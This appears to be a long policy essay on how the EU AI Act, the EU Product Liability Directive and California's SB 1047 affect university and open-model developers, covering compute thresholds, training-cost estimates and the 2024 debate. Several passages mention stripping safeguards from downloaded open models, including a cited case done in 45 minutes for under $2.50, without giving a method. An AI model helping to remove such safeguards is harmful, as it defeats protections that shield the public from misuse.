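The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as sorting job applicants and assessing students, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, and keep records throughout the system's life. These rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated this October.

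The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. Technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden heavier than the legislators had expected. Providers who follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the matching rules, but by October 2026 the standards organizations had published only one such standard, on quality management. Without the postponement, a small laboratory would have had to work out for itself what the Act required.

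The delay makes no difference to a prototype that stays in the laboratory, since Article 2(8) already exempts it. It helps researchers who make a prototype available to outsiders, such as by letting employers try a résumé-screening tool online. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the rules will cover systems already in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A prototype released before those dates could therefore remain outside the rules indefinitely, unless researchers keep redesigning it. Mondaq adds that the position of public authorities is unclear, which could matter to state universities and public hospitals. A four-year doctoral project that begins now will end after both dates, so its supervisor should not rely on the delay.

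Whether a prototype is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, as described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, require providers to assess this purpose before release, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet. A researcher who publishes a résumé-scoring model so that others can study hiring bias has a good argument that it is not intended for hiring. The argument would be much weaker if the project's web page invited employers to upload applications. The student's question-answering page is easier to defend as a demonstration of Finnish language processing than as a service that tells patients what dose to take.

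*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text, reports that stakeholders wanted guidance on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and product development. Their request shows that the doubts extend beyond two legal scholars, though medical research is a different setting from a student's upload.

The Omnibus also added a ban that affects open developers sooner. From December 2, 2026, the Act prohibits placing on the market AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not apply to prohibited systems.

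Most of the deterrence here is intended. A research group that releases an image generator should filter its training data and test what the system produces, but it cannot stop people from retraining a downloaded copy to remove the safeguards. The preamble partly accounts for this. Under it, the question is whether safeguards withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and open-source release is a factor in deciding what corrections a provider must make. An open-source developer who took sensible precautions would probably be safe, but the preamble does not specify how much filtering is enough.

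### Compensation for harm

The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, and the Commission's guidelines do not apply to the separate laws on compensation. The most important of these laws for software is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law. EU member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, property damage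 and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that developers create or supply outside a commercial activity. Its preamble explains what this means more clearly than the AI Act does. Putting such software on an open repository does not make it available on the market unless the developer does so commercially, and supply by a non-profit organization is generally not commercial. Supplying software for a price is commercial, as is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security or compatibility. Although the Directive is a separate law, it uses the same concept of commercial activity as the AI Act, which supports the narrower reading of the Act that Wernick and Meding reject.

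The exclusion fits AI models imperfectly, because the preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code. A student who publishes weights and code under a permissive license has a strong claim to the exclusion, but the claim is less certain for someone who publishes only the weights. A model released under a research-only license would not meet the preamble's description of free and open-source software.

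Suppose a company takes the student's model from the repository and builds it into a paid app that tells patients how to take their medicines. The model gets a dose wrong and a patient is injured. Under the Directive, the company is liable as the app's manufacturer, even though the defect came from a free component, and the student is not liable. The company chose to use the model for medical advice, could have tested it for that purpose, and can include the cost of insurance in the app's price. This largely avoids the problem, described earlier, of holding people strictly liable for models they give away.

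If a company publishes its model's weights to attract customers for its paid services, a court could well find that the release was commercial, which would make the company strictly liable for defects. The same release might still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Commission does not count optional paid services as monetization. The company might keep the weights private to avoid liability. University researchers would then lose access to the model, even though the liability law exempts their own non-commercial releases.

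The Directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the injured patient could still sue the student. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to win. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The student therefore avoids these rules, but negligence law still differs between the 27 member states, and a model on a public repository can cause harm in any of them.

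## Which academic and open models cross the thresholds

Under the American state laws and most of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, a developer's duties depend first on how much compute went into training. Anyone can estimate this from two figures that many developers publish.

### Estimating training compute

The standard approximation, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models, is

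*training compute ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only the active parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

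The formula is accurate enough for most purposes. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The *Apertus* paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more. That gap matters only to a developer very close to a threshold.

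### Real models against the thresholds

The table uses the developers' own totals for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and the first Apertus 70B. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites the totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The other figures come from the formula. Meta's total for Llama implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that *ÜberWeb* lists for a smaller Llama model. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives "up to" 6 trillion tokens for the whole OLMo 2 family, so the OLMo row is a maximum.

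| Model | Developer | Basis | Operations | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 3B | Company | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | Below | Below | Below |
| Apertus 8B | Universities | 8 billion, 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| OLMo 2 32B | Non-profit | 32 billion, up to 6 trillion | Up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Qwen3-8B | Company | 8 billion, 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
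| DeepSeek-V3 | Company | Developer's figure | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Apertus 70B | Universities | Developer's figure | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Universities | Apertus 70B plus 2 trillion tokens | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Company | Developer's figure | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |

None of these models would make its developer a frontier developer under the American laws. Apertus 1.5 would need about 13 times as much compute to reach the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B would need more than two and a half times as much. But the largest company models in the table date from 2024, and newer open-weight models may have used more compute. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was, would cross 10²⁵ at about 46 billion active parameters and 10²⁶ at about 460 billion.

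The EU's 10²³ guideline for general-purpose models is much easier to cross. Only the smallest model in the table is below it. A model the size of Bloom, the 2022 volunteer project with 176 billion parameters, would cross it after training on 95 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Apertus used. So a research group that trains a useful language model from scratch should expect to cross it, and to depend on the exemptions or on the argument that its release is not commercial.

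Apertus is also close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes further training of the original 70-billion-parameter model, rather than a new model trained from scratch. Because the EU counts cumulative compute, this raised the total to about three-quarters of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Training on another 6 trillion tokens would take it over. The universities would then owe the full systemic-risk duties if the release counted as commercial.

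The latest OLMo generation is further from the threshold. The larger of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 32 billion parameters, so it would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Fine-tuning

A student who fine-tunes Apertus 8B on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, uses about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations (6 × 8 billion × 100 million). The EU's threshold for modified models, a third of the original model's training compute, is 50,000 times higher.

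Even a major modification can stay under the one-third compute threshold. The Apertus team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion more tokens, which taught it to process images and audio and quadrupled the length of text it could handle. This used about 27% as much compute as the original training, so an unrelated laboratory that did the same work on a downloaded copy would not have become the provider.

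### What the thresholds cost

Cloud companies rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, by the hour. The table below assumes that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The speed is realistic for an efficient run, since the figures in *Olmo 3* work out to about 3.8 × 10¹⁴. The price is only an assumption, because rates depend on the chip, the contract and the date. The last column shows what would happen if prices fell by 90%.

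| Threshold | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $0.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, probable general-purpose model) | 69,000 | $140,000 | $14,000 |
| 10²⁵ (EU, presumed systemic risk) | 6.9 million | $14 million | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ (American state laws and federal bill) | 69 million | $140 million | $14 million |

The round figure of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations in the earlier examples corresponds to a price of about $1.44 an hour.

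Academic runs may cost somewhat more than the table shows. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run for the original Apertus 70B took around 6 million GPU-hours, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. At that speed, each cost would be nearly 30% higher. Projects also have to pay for more than the final run. Xu and colleagues count roughly 2 million GPU-hours in the logged training runs for Apertus 1.5, but the project's total allocation of 9 million also had to cover experiments, evaluation and later training stages.

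An ordinary research grant could plausibly pay for 10²³ operations. One server with eight GPUs would perform that many in a year of continuous use, so even a laboratory using only its own modest equipment could cross the threshold.

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP requires a national programme. At the speed of the original Apertus run, the 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 would have been just enough for a single training run of that size. Few university groups could expect a similar allocation, which is at the top end of academic computing, but publicly funded researchers can already get enough computing time to train a model in the EU's highest tier.

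An ordinary research grant doesn't pay for anywhere near 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, ranked among the ten most powerful in the world in 2025 and has 10,752 GPUs of the type used for that training. It would still need about nine months at full speed, with no other users, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### How fixed thresholds drift

These conclusions will not last, because a fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach as compute prices fall. If prices fell by 90%, as in the table's last column, a project with the resources of Apertus could become a frontier developer under the American laws.

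SB 1047's $100 million minimum would have kept such a project outside its main test. But at $0.20 per GPU-hour, a developer could have used about seven times the compute threshold without being covered. The revenue tests in the newer state laws offer less protection, since they only keep small developers out of the heavier tier. The EU's thresholds have neither a cost minimum nor a revenue test, although the Commission can change them.

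Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. Small developers can therefore build more capable models while staying below a threshold, which may lead legislators to lower it.

Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the growth at about four times a year since 2010. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would equal only a tenth of the leading model's compute after 20 months. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵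 and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Most of these could come from a few large companies, so the forecast does not show that universities will be among the developers.

Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds may have to move in either direction. Regulators might lower a threshold because efficient methods make smaller models more dangerous, or raise it because the models above it have proved fairly safe or because it has begun to burden developers with few resources. A university planning a five-year project therefore cannot assume that the threshold will stay the same.

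### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Research on scaling laws shows that models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, which tend to come with greater capabilities. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Compute is also easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler do not think compute should decide which safety measures a developer must take.

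In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that better data and training methods now account for much of the progress in AI, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, get worse as models grow but already occur in models far below either threshold.

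Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters, which easily beats Bloom with 176 billion. This is good evidence against using parameter counts but weaker evidence against using compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. Qwen3-8B has a quarter of the parameters of OLMo 2 32B, yet it took at least 40% more compute to train. Her evidence that carefully chosen data can replace some compute is a stronger argument against the thresholds, because they are set in compute.

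She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, and a risk index that combines several measures. A percentile would solve the problem of drift, since it would rise as the largest developers used more compute. But a laboratory that started training in March could not know where that year's percentile would fall. Regulators could use the previous year's models instead, but this would only help with short projects, not with research that takes several years, such as a doctorate.

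Hooker is right that a model below the threshold may be dangerous, but failing to cover it exposes the public to risk and does not deter small developers. The opposite error, covering a harmless model, could chill research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that this error does little harm when the duty is only to register or report, because some companies will simply do more paperwork than regulators intended. That seems right for the short reports that the American state laws require of small frontier developers, but it is less convincing for the much heavier duties of the EU's systemic-risk tier.

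Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the smaller model gains abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for this by counting a distilled model's compute as up to about ten times higher. If a university distilled a model with the same training compute as OLMo 2 32B, the full adjustment would raise its count from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put it in the EU's highest tier. This would close a gap in the rules, but mostly by extending them to developers with small budgets.

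The other is heavy use of compute after training, for example by letting a model work on a problem for much longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, at least until extra compute stops helping. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold imposes duties based on this compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that combines training compute with compute used afterward. A company that runs its own model could calculate it, but a laboratory that publishes weights does not know how much compute others will use to run them, so it could not work out whether it was covered, even after release.

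### Adding a capability test

Heim and Koessler consider a model's capabilities a better guide to its risk than training compute, but capabilities are much harder to measure, and developers cannot measure them before training the model. If a law used capability tests instead of a compute threshold, a laboratory would have to spend its grant on training before it knew which legal duties applied.

A fixed benchmark score could be an awkward legal threshold. Xu and colleagues tested the Apertus models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The original 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.9% and the updated one 56.7%, so a legal limit of 55% would have changed the model's status after an update that mainly added images, audio and longer texts. Small choices in scoring can matter even more. EuroVLM, another open model, scored 15.8% on a test of questions about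 diagrams when the software accepted only a bare letter as an answer, and 64.3% on the same responses when it also accepted answers in prose. A law would have to specify the scoring as well as the test, and the test might soon be out of date.

A vaguer standard, such as "dangerous capabilities", would last longer but leave developers less sure of their position. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes this as a general trade-off between specific rules and broad principles. It recommends starting mainly with principles for the most advanced AI, partly because it assumes that the developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a company with a legal department but does not hold for most university groups, and the paper says that more specific rules might be preferable if its assumptions are wrong.

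The effect on small developers depends largely on whether legislators join the compute and capability tests with "or" or "and". If a law covers models that exceed a compute threshold *or* have dangerous capabilities, developers below the threshold must test their models to be certain that the law doesn't cover them. The Apertus team was able to test versions of its models with the safety refusals removed and give outside evaluators access to them, but a doctoral student probably could not do the same. If the law covers only models that exceed the threshold *and* have dangerous capabilities, the student only needs to calculate the model's training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly suggests that a compute threshold could clarify the scope of policies that refer broadly to dangerous systems. However, a law that uses "and" would not cover a dangerous model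 trained with little compute.

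## What researchers and developers said the rules would do

In the summer of 2024, professors, open-source developers and members of Congress warned that SB 1047 would damage academic research, although academic models were far below the bill's thresholds. Their letters and articles are good evidence of how they expected deterrence to work but poor evidence of how often it would happen, because people who feel strongly are more likely to sign a letter.

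### What opponents predicted

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expected developers to fear the courts. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a team that releases a model after taking precautions it sincerely considers reasonable. A few years later, a prosecutor persuades a jury that they were not. Ng predicted that some developers would hire expensive lawyers and others would "simply refrain" from releasing their most advanced products. Calfee and Craswell modeled this kind of uncertain legal standard, which in Ng's example affects whether developers release a model at all.

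Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation of criticism, quotes a comment that researchers might "feel unsafe trying out ideas" if the law could hold them responsible just for attempting to train a model.

Other opponents worried more that large companies would stop publishing models. In a letter of August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote that smaller companies have advanced models only because bigger companies make them available. She argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology, so developers would stop releasing open models. A coalition made a similar argument about science in a letter published by the R Street Institute. Researchers who study the safety and inner workings of AI systems have relied on open models, and the coalition thought they could lose access to future ones.

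Researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California made the same prediction in a signed statement, writing that the bill would chill open releases "to the detriment of our research", according to Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*. The article adds that researchers from more than 20 other institutions joined them. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, lists the campuses and says the signatories ranged from graduate students to faculty, but gives no names or numbers. Unlike most other opponents, who predicted what someone else would do, the signatories described a loss to their own work.

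Ben Brooks explained why the duties might be harder to meet for open models than for closed ones in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024). He was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The bill required developers to guard against misuse and harmful modification, but they have little control over a model once others have downloaded it. They also had to make it possible to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model, which Brooks considered incompatible with letting people run copies in private. He expected few if any developers to publish covered models, and he expected independent researchers and small businesses to suffer even though the bill did not cover them.

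In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research laboratory Answer.AI, described a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that outside developers had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the fine-tuned one called it a sovereign state with a disputed status. The fine-tuning used about one eight-hundredth of the compute needed to reach the 25% cut-off in the June 2024 draft, so the original developer would have remained responsible for a model that behaved very differently.

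Howard wanted the law to regulate deployment, meaning running a model as part of a product or service, and not the publication of weights. He also argued that the bill's definition of an AI model did not cover models trained only to predict the next word. The bill would therefore apply to almost no large models if read literally, but would block large open releases entirely if courts read it more broadly. He later added that privacy committee staff had told him the definition was written for AI systems and mistakenly applied to models.

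The best-known critic was Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted that liability for misuse would make developers "pull back", that programmers would hesitate to build on models someone might later shut down, and that students would lose access to open weights. She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but feared they would cross it if universities received the funding she thought they needed.

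In a joint letter, Mozilla (2024) and the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face also expected start-ups and universities to eventually exceed the compute threshold. They wanted a clearer explanation of "reasonable assurance" and a definition of open source that included models released with some legal or technical restrictions. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but said public and philanthropic organizations might train covered models too.

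### How supporters answered

On August 7, the day of Lofgren's letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in support of the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They said it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, which is more than any but the largest start-ups could afford. They added that developers would not need a license or permission to train a model, and would not be strictly liable even for a catastrophe. In an article for Fortune, Bengio predicted that the bill would encourage research into AI safety.

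About 80 academics, nearly half of them doctoral students, later signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They wrote that many of them worked with open and closed models every day. They accepted that the bill might lead developers to withhold some open models, and defended this by arguing that nobody can take back published weights. In their view, liability would stop a release only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high.

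That last argument is too strong, because a developer who is confident that a model is safe may still fear a mistaken verdict or the cost of a trial, as Ng's example shows. This is especially true of a developer who gives the model away. The letter gives good reasons to deter dangerous releases, but it does not show that the bill would have deterred only those.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, supported the bill although he wanted companies to keep publishing advanced open models. In *SB 1047*, he said he thought the cost thresholds protected small companies, and that the shutdown requirement no longer threatened open models because it applied only to computers the developer controlled. He agreed that the bill's original wording had been incompatible with open release.

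The sponsors made similar points in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats. They added, correctly, that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. Hardly anyone spends that much, though, and the original developer still had to take precautions for all cheaper changes, including the kind Howard described.

### The claims against the text

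A claim could be true of one draft but not the next, so the table compares some of the main claims with the text at the time. It draws on Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which checked claims by opponents but not by supporters.

| Claim | Text at the time | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (promoted by the start-up investor Y Combinator) | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | False |
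| The bill would punish "budding coders" (Li) | Covered only models with over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, or very large fine-tuning runs | False as a claim about legal duties |
| Developers would need a way to shut down open models after release (Li) | Duty limited to derivatives the developer controlled, with no such limit for "a covered model" | Arguable until the August amendments |
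| Regulators could extend the bill to small teams that fine-tune (Ng) | Regulators could lower the compute threshold for fine-tuning from 2027, and there was no minimum cost | Sound until the August amendments |
| Original developers would answer for other people's changes (Howard) | They kept responsibility unless fine-tuning used over 25% of the original compute | Sound, but they had to take precautions, not guarantee safety |
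| The bill applied only to models costing over $100 million (Bengio and colleagues) | No minimum cost for fine-tuned models | True of original training only |
| Developers were not responsible for copies that others ran (Werbach) | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from derivatives | Too broad |

The perjury claim was false because, as Brookings explains, California convicts people of perjury only if they willfully state something they know to be untrue. An honest mistake about what a model could do would not have been perjury. Ng, who was more careful than Y Combinator, warned that perjury could lead to jail but also suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they had not meant to lie. The August amendments replaced the penalty of perjury with ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government.

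Opponents also exaggerated how much certainty the bill required of developers. Researchers at Caltech objected that guaranteeing a model's safety in every possible use was "virtually impossible", but the bill required "reasonable assurance", and expressly not full or practical certainty. Mozilla more fairly pointed out that the definition of "reasonable assurance" was open-ended, since it specified what developers did not have to prove but not what would be enough.

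Li's claim about small developers depended partly on a misreading. She said the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million, but since June it had covered only models that met both conditions. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June that the bill would not cover any existing system.

It is harder to decide who was right about the shutdown duty. Brookings writes that earlier drafts had unambiguously limited it to models under the developer's control. That fits the June 5 draft but not the vaguer February one, so Werbach's account of the original wording is more accurate. When Li wrote, the bill expressly applied this limit only to derivatives. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a public reply to Li, Marcus argued that the duty no longer applied to open models that had left the developer's control. His reading was better, because even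 an unmodified downloaded copy counted as a derivative. But a cautious lawyer could have disagreed until the legislature repeated the limit in August.

Brookings also rejects a claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of training costs. The firm had a point in July, when it replied to a letter from Senator Wiener, because the bill still lacked the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Ng identified this gap, though the compute threshold protected small teams for the time being.

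The opponents' best criticism was about liability for modified models. Brookings concedes that under the May draft, someone could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, called this "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining. The later thresholds did little about cheap modifications, and Brookings notes that removing the safeguards from a leading open model took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Brookings accepts that a jury might therefore decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless, although a jury could already do so under existing negligence law.

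Critics still raised this objection after the August amendments. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the State Assembly, Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that the changes had made the bill more flexible and clearer. They supported the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, but still expected the bill to push developers of highly capable systems towards closed models. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, agreed that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source, but thought compliance would remain a significant burden because developers cannot track what others do to their code.

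### Deterrence by mistaken belief

A false belief about a law can deter people as much as a true one. If a student abandons a translation model for fear of being jailed for someone else's misuse of it, society loses the model even though no prosecutor could have charged her. Raising the compute threshold would not help her, since her project already falls below it. She needs a short official statement that the law does not apply to her project.

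SB 1047 was easy to misunderstand because the legislature amended it ten times in less than seven months, and summaries went out of date. On August 9, CalChamber, a business lobby that followed the bill closely, was still telling readers that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training a covered model, although the privacy committee had removed that step in June. A volunteer who read about the bill once could easily have made the same mistake.

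It is harder to decide whether to blame the law when people are deterred by a misunderstanding of it. Drafters should answer for confusion caused by complicated wording, and Ng reported that even a senior government lawyer had found the bill difficult to follow. But if every mistaken fear counted against the law, opponents could make any law look more harmful by misdescribing it. Y Combinator's warning about jail had little basis in the text, and if it deterred any developers, the campaign against the bill was largely responsible.

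Brookings documents the false claims but does not identify anyone who gave up a project because of them. It says the exaggerated accounts of "reasonable assurance" probably did help persuade lawmakers to replace that standard with "reasonable care", which was more familiar to developers but probably required less of them.

### The speakers' interests

Many opponents stood to gain from the bill's defeat. According to TIME, Li's billion-dollar start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. Stability AI published open models, and Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing them. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator's letter carried the names of more than 140 technology companies. These interests are a reason to check the opponents' claims, but some opponents also had relevant knowledge from their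 work. Brooks worked for a company that had to decide whether to publish models, so he was well placed to know which duties would cause it problems.

Supporters also had interests, though less often financial ones. Stuart Russell directs a research center at Berkeley devoted to keeping AI under human control, and several other signatories of the academics' letter worked on AI safety. Their reputations and some of their funding depend on others taking catastrophic risks seriously. The campaign for the bill published both professors' letters on its website.

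The concessions on each side are more informative than the main arguments because they went against the speakers' aims. Li, who opposed the bill, agreed that it did not cover academic models at the time, and its academic supporters agreed that it might prevent some open releases. Werbach's support also carries some weight, since he valued open models and had expected to dislike the bill. Researchers losing access to open models is therefore a more credible worry than the bill covering their own models, though nobody could say how many models companies would have withheld.

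The number of signatures also cannot show what academics as a group thought. Researchers from Berkeley and Stanford signed statements on both sides, and neither statement recorded how many colleagues had declined to sign.

### The open-weights letters of 2026

Two years later, the argument had moved from liability to access. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open models. Within four days the letter had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which are better known for closed models. The signatories asked the federal government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets, and address unlawful distillation through narrow rules.

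The immediate threat came from a trade dispute rather than a safety law. A White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling an Anthropic model, and the Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions. Two days before the Nvidia letter, which Y Combinator signed, nearly 200 start-ups organized as the Little Tech Association had asked the Trump administration not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers.

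These companies had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and venture capital firms invest in start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and considered models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Expensive tests could discourage some releases, but a rule limited to highly capable models would not affect most academic ones.

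The start-ups' letter is good evidence that small companies value open models, but not that safety regulation deters anyone from making them. If a survey found that 80% of start-ups used open-weight models, that would indicate how many could be hurt if developers stopped releasing them. It would not measure deterrence, because a start-up that uses open models may never have considered publishing one. The figure could also rise while deterrence was getting worse, if more companies came to rely on fewer releases.

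To measure deterrence, researchers would have to ask people who had recently trained or fine-tuned a model whether they had withheld it, and why. They would need to choose the sample themselves, for instance from people who had published conference papers, instead of inviting volunteers. They should also ask what respondents thought the law required, to check whether the duty that deterred them was real. Li, Ng, Brooks, Mozilla and the academic supporters cited no survey of this kind. Lofgren and Eshoo described the most extensive consultation, with fifteen congressional hearings since 2019 and regular contact between their staff and academics, companies and open-source developers. Lawmakers can learn what people fear from such conversations, but they would need a survey to estimate how many have changed their plans.

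## What developers and researchers did once rules applied

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, making it possible to compare predictions with behavior. Much of that behavior is visible on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, where developers describe their work and users comment on it.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the platform for explicit references to the Act. They collected all public repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. These included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", mostly demonstration apps. They also gathered about 4.2 million repository cards (pages where owners describe their work), 1 million discussions,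 and more than 70 million commit messages, the short notes developers attach to each change.

They searched this text for the Act's name, its official number and the abbreviation "AIA", which produced 3,332 matches. Two coders independently categorized each match, then settled their disagreements. The coders had initially chosen the same category for 96% of all matches and 85% of the discussions. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English, partly because "aia" is also the standard code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

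That left 1,567 genuine references. The paper's counts for cards differ by one or two in places, so that column's figures are approximate.

| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims compliance or assigns responsibility for it | 1,128 | 16 | 63 |
| Helps people learn about the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
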